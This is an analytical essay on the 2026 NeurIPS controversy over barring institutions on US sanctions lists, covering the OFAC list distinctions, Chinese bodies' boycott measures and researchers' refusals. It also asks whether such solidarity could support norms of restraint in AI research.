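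Individual researchers had started refusing to review or take senior roles before the apology. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not referee for NeurIPS that year. She had no connection with a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. An AI-generated summary in Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) lists three more refusals. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, both of the Chinese company Tencent, turned down senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. These three refusals are less certain than Tan's because the summary contains a serious error about the sanctions lists.

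In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. It added that the committee running the conference was "particularly saddened" by the foundation's mistake.

### A broad database and a narrower list

The search tool belongs to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs economic sanctions. It covers several lists with very different consequences. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blogger's analysis, explains the two that mattered most here.

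| List | What it forbids | What it meant for NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Almost any dealing with Americans, including services; the US also freezes assets | Barred under both versions of the rule |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Non-SDN) | Americans may not trade the companies' securities | Barred under the first version, allowed under the second |

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second list, which bars Americans from buying shares in the listed companies but not from reviewing their engineers' papers. NeurIPS appeared to exclude both companies anyway because it linked to the general search tool, and it appeared to exclude AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk for the same reason. The Wire China took the rule to cover the companies' collaborators as well, which could have led NeurIPS to reject a university professor's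 paper because one co-author worked at Huawei.

News coverage mixed up the lists. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's page puts Huawei on the SDN list, and Yicai Global wrote of the "entity list", a separate set of export controls run by the US Commerce Department. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* attributes the narrow SDN wording to the original handbook. That is probably wrong, because Caixin's report from the evening before the apology describes the broader wording, and the organisers later said they had both replaced the link and clarified their text.

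The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars anyone on the SDN list and anyone whom the organisers "reasonably" believe to represent or be affiliated with someone on it. Institutions in the Non-SDN category may submit. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which is not reassuring because NeurIPS had just blamed another mistake about sanctions on its lawyers' communication.

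The correction was therefore only a partial retreat. Global Times and Tang both put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, and all of them remain excluded. It is unclear how many employ AI researchers. The Wire China describes the list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, so the exclusion may affect few likely authors. But a list with that many Chinese entities must be broader than that description.

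The law may not require even the narrower rule. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. This let journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large US engineering society, go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. But the reversal concerned embargoed countries, not people named on the SDN list, and according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* no court has decided whether peer review counts as a forbidden service. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least say whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

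### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

The IEEE went through a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its entity list, the society barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the CCF protested much as it did in 2026. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the department then clarified that peer review was not a controlled service under its export rules, and the restriction ended.

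Both organisations read American law more strictly than they had to, and both backed down after an outcry in China. In 2019 a government department settled what the law meant, but in 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation changed its own reading without any statement from OFAC, so a later board with more cautious lawyers could change it back. Chinese researchers would have little say, since the blogger found nobody from a mainland Chinese institution on the foundation's board in 2025.

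The two cases also suggest that protest works best when the organisation has gone further than the law requires. The IEEE and NeurIPS could both give Chinese researchers most of what they wanted without breaking US law. Neither case shows what an American professional society would do if the government actually ordered it to exclude Huawei.

### After the apology

CAST did not lift its measures in response. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still would not count NeurIPS papers, and it does not seem to have announced a change since. But the measures are milder than some accounts suggest. They cover only CAST's own funding and projects, and CAST promised to recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese societies had evaluated fairly. They also apply only to the 2026 conference, so CAST can let them lapse without admitting it has backed down.

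The CCF apparently did not carry out its threat. NeurIPS still had the CCF's top grade in May on myhuiban's *NeurIPS 2026*, a page on a conference-tracking site, and in June on SJTU's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, a list kept at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither is the CCF's official list, and neither could show whether the CCF had formally withdrawn its call for a boycott. The Chinese Association of Automation removed NeurIPS from its list unconditionally, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*, and there is no sign that it has restored the conference.

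Researchers in China had until the deadline in early May to decide for themselves whether to submit. One told The Wire China that he was still unsure, partly because his co-authors worked in different places under different constraints. Another, a former area chair, said that many of his peers had decided against submitting because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He added that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

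It is hard to tell whether many people stayed away. NeurIPS does not seem to have published the number of papers submitted to the main conference in 2026, or the nationalities of its authors and reviewers. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025. But the 2026 conference has sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which may have attracted proposals from people who would not have travelled to a single site. The worldwide total could also have grown even if Chinese participation fell.

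Most of the evidence of Chinese participation concerns prominent people. The organising committee still lists Yisen Wang of Peking University and a member from the Chinese company Ant Group. Shortly before the opening in Sydney, due on 6 December, 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) announced that Liu Tieyan would be the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026悉尼见！与有趣的头脑，共赴一场灵感之约* (2026) advertised a gathering for people going to Sydney. So there was no complete boycott, but a few prominent names and one gathering are little evidence of what thousands of ordinary authors did.

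IJCAI, an older AI conference, gives a reason to doubt that Chinese researchers always follow the CCF's list. The CCF had downgraded it, but 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers did not submit less to it in 2026 and that visa problems kept them from attending. However, downgrading a conference is a weaker step than boycotting it.

The authors' affiliations should eventually give a better answer. In Carnegie China's sample, 41 percent of authors at the 2025 conference worked in China. If half of them had stayed away in 2026 and nothing else had changed, the share would be about 26 percent, and a drop that large would almost certainly show up in a similar study. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because some authors probably sent their papers to other conferences for unrelated reasons.

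### Solidarity or obedience?

On one reading, researchers in several countries defended an institution they shared, and won within days. Tan's refusal best supports this reading, since she had nothing to gain from the change and no Chinese body could tell her what to do. Jiang's refusal in Illinois also supports it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive", and some researchers wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction altogether. The CCF framed its objection as a defence of openness and equality, principles most scientists accept, and offered to drop its threat if the organisers corrected the rule.

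The other reading is that the community divided because national bodies directed their members. Chinese societies issued statements within three days of each other, and the automation society repeated much of the CCF's language. CAST controls money and recognition, so its measures did more than appeal to researchers' consciences. The strongest evidence for this reading is what CAST did after the apology, when Huawei could submit again. It kept its penalties, redirected its funds partly to Chinese conferences, and left researchers worrying about how a submission would look. Researchers who stayed away because of that worry were acting out of fear of their own institutions rather than solidarity with Huawei's engineers.

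CAST could answer, without contradicting itself, that the dispute was not over, because a conference that calls itself international still applied American sanctions to hundreds of Chinese entities. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, made a similar argument when he wrote that Chinese scientists could not always tie their fate to rules that others had made. But he seems to have kept helping to run NeurIPS at the time, which suggests that a researcher could share CAST's complaint without joining the boycott.

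The speed of the reversal fits both readings. Reviewers' refusals and the loss of Chinese papers both threatened the conference's reputation. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the organisers posted a vague response on the 26th, a day before CAST cut its funding. If so, CAST's penalties may have hastened the correction but did not start it. The blogger thinks a shortage of reviewers would have been especially damaging. But a full boycott would also have reduced the number of papers to review, so the worst case for NeurIPS was that Chinese researchers would keep submitting papers but stop reviewing.

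The first reading seems to describe the days before the apology fairly well, at least outside China. The second explains more of what CAST did afterwards. Neither describes Chinese researchers as a group, since some stayed away out of fear while others served on the committee or prepared their talks. Tan welcomed the clarification but objected that academic publishing remained "subject to unilateral U.S. control". The solidarity had limits, however, and there is little sign that researchers outside China continued to refuse on behalf of those who were still barred.

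### Access and restraint

Researchers who fought the sanctions rule wanted more people to be able to publish, whereas a norm of restraint would require them to publish less or leave a system unbuilt. Tan could refuse to review without worrying that a rival would gain from it, and an author at Huawei had an obvious interest in winning the dispute. Researchers deciding whether to hold back a result would face the assurance problem, because a rival who did not hold back could gain. People who defend each other's right to publish may therefore still refuse to delay their own results.

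Some NeurIPS rules do ask for restraint. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. These rules apply to everyone who submits, whatever their country. They are also easy to satisfy, because a method for guiding drones can have another primary goal, and most authors would never have submitted weapons research anyway. Nobody in the March dispute demanded that the organisers enforce them more strictly.

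The dispute may even have made it harder to enforce restraint by excluding violators from conferences. The CCF said that NeurIPS politicised academic exchange by banning submissions from specific institutions, an objection that applies whichever institutions are banned. If NeurIPS barred a Chinese company for training a system that researchers everywhere had agreed not to build, the CCF could make the same complaint, and the company could point out that an American foundation had once barred Huawei by mistake. The penalty would be easier to defend if scientists from both countries had written it beforehand and applied it first to someone on their own side.

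A boycott would test restraint more closely if the participants had to give up something they wanted. For example, Chinese and American reviewers might refuse to handle papers on AI systems that improve themselves, and their own laboratories might then withhold such papers. The March refusals show that some researchers can act within three days when they think a conference has treated colleagues unfairly, but they have not yet staged a similar protest over a conference publishing something dangerous.
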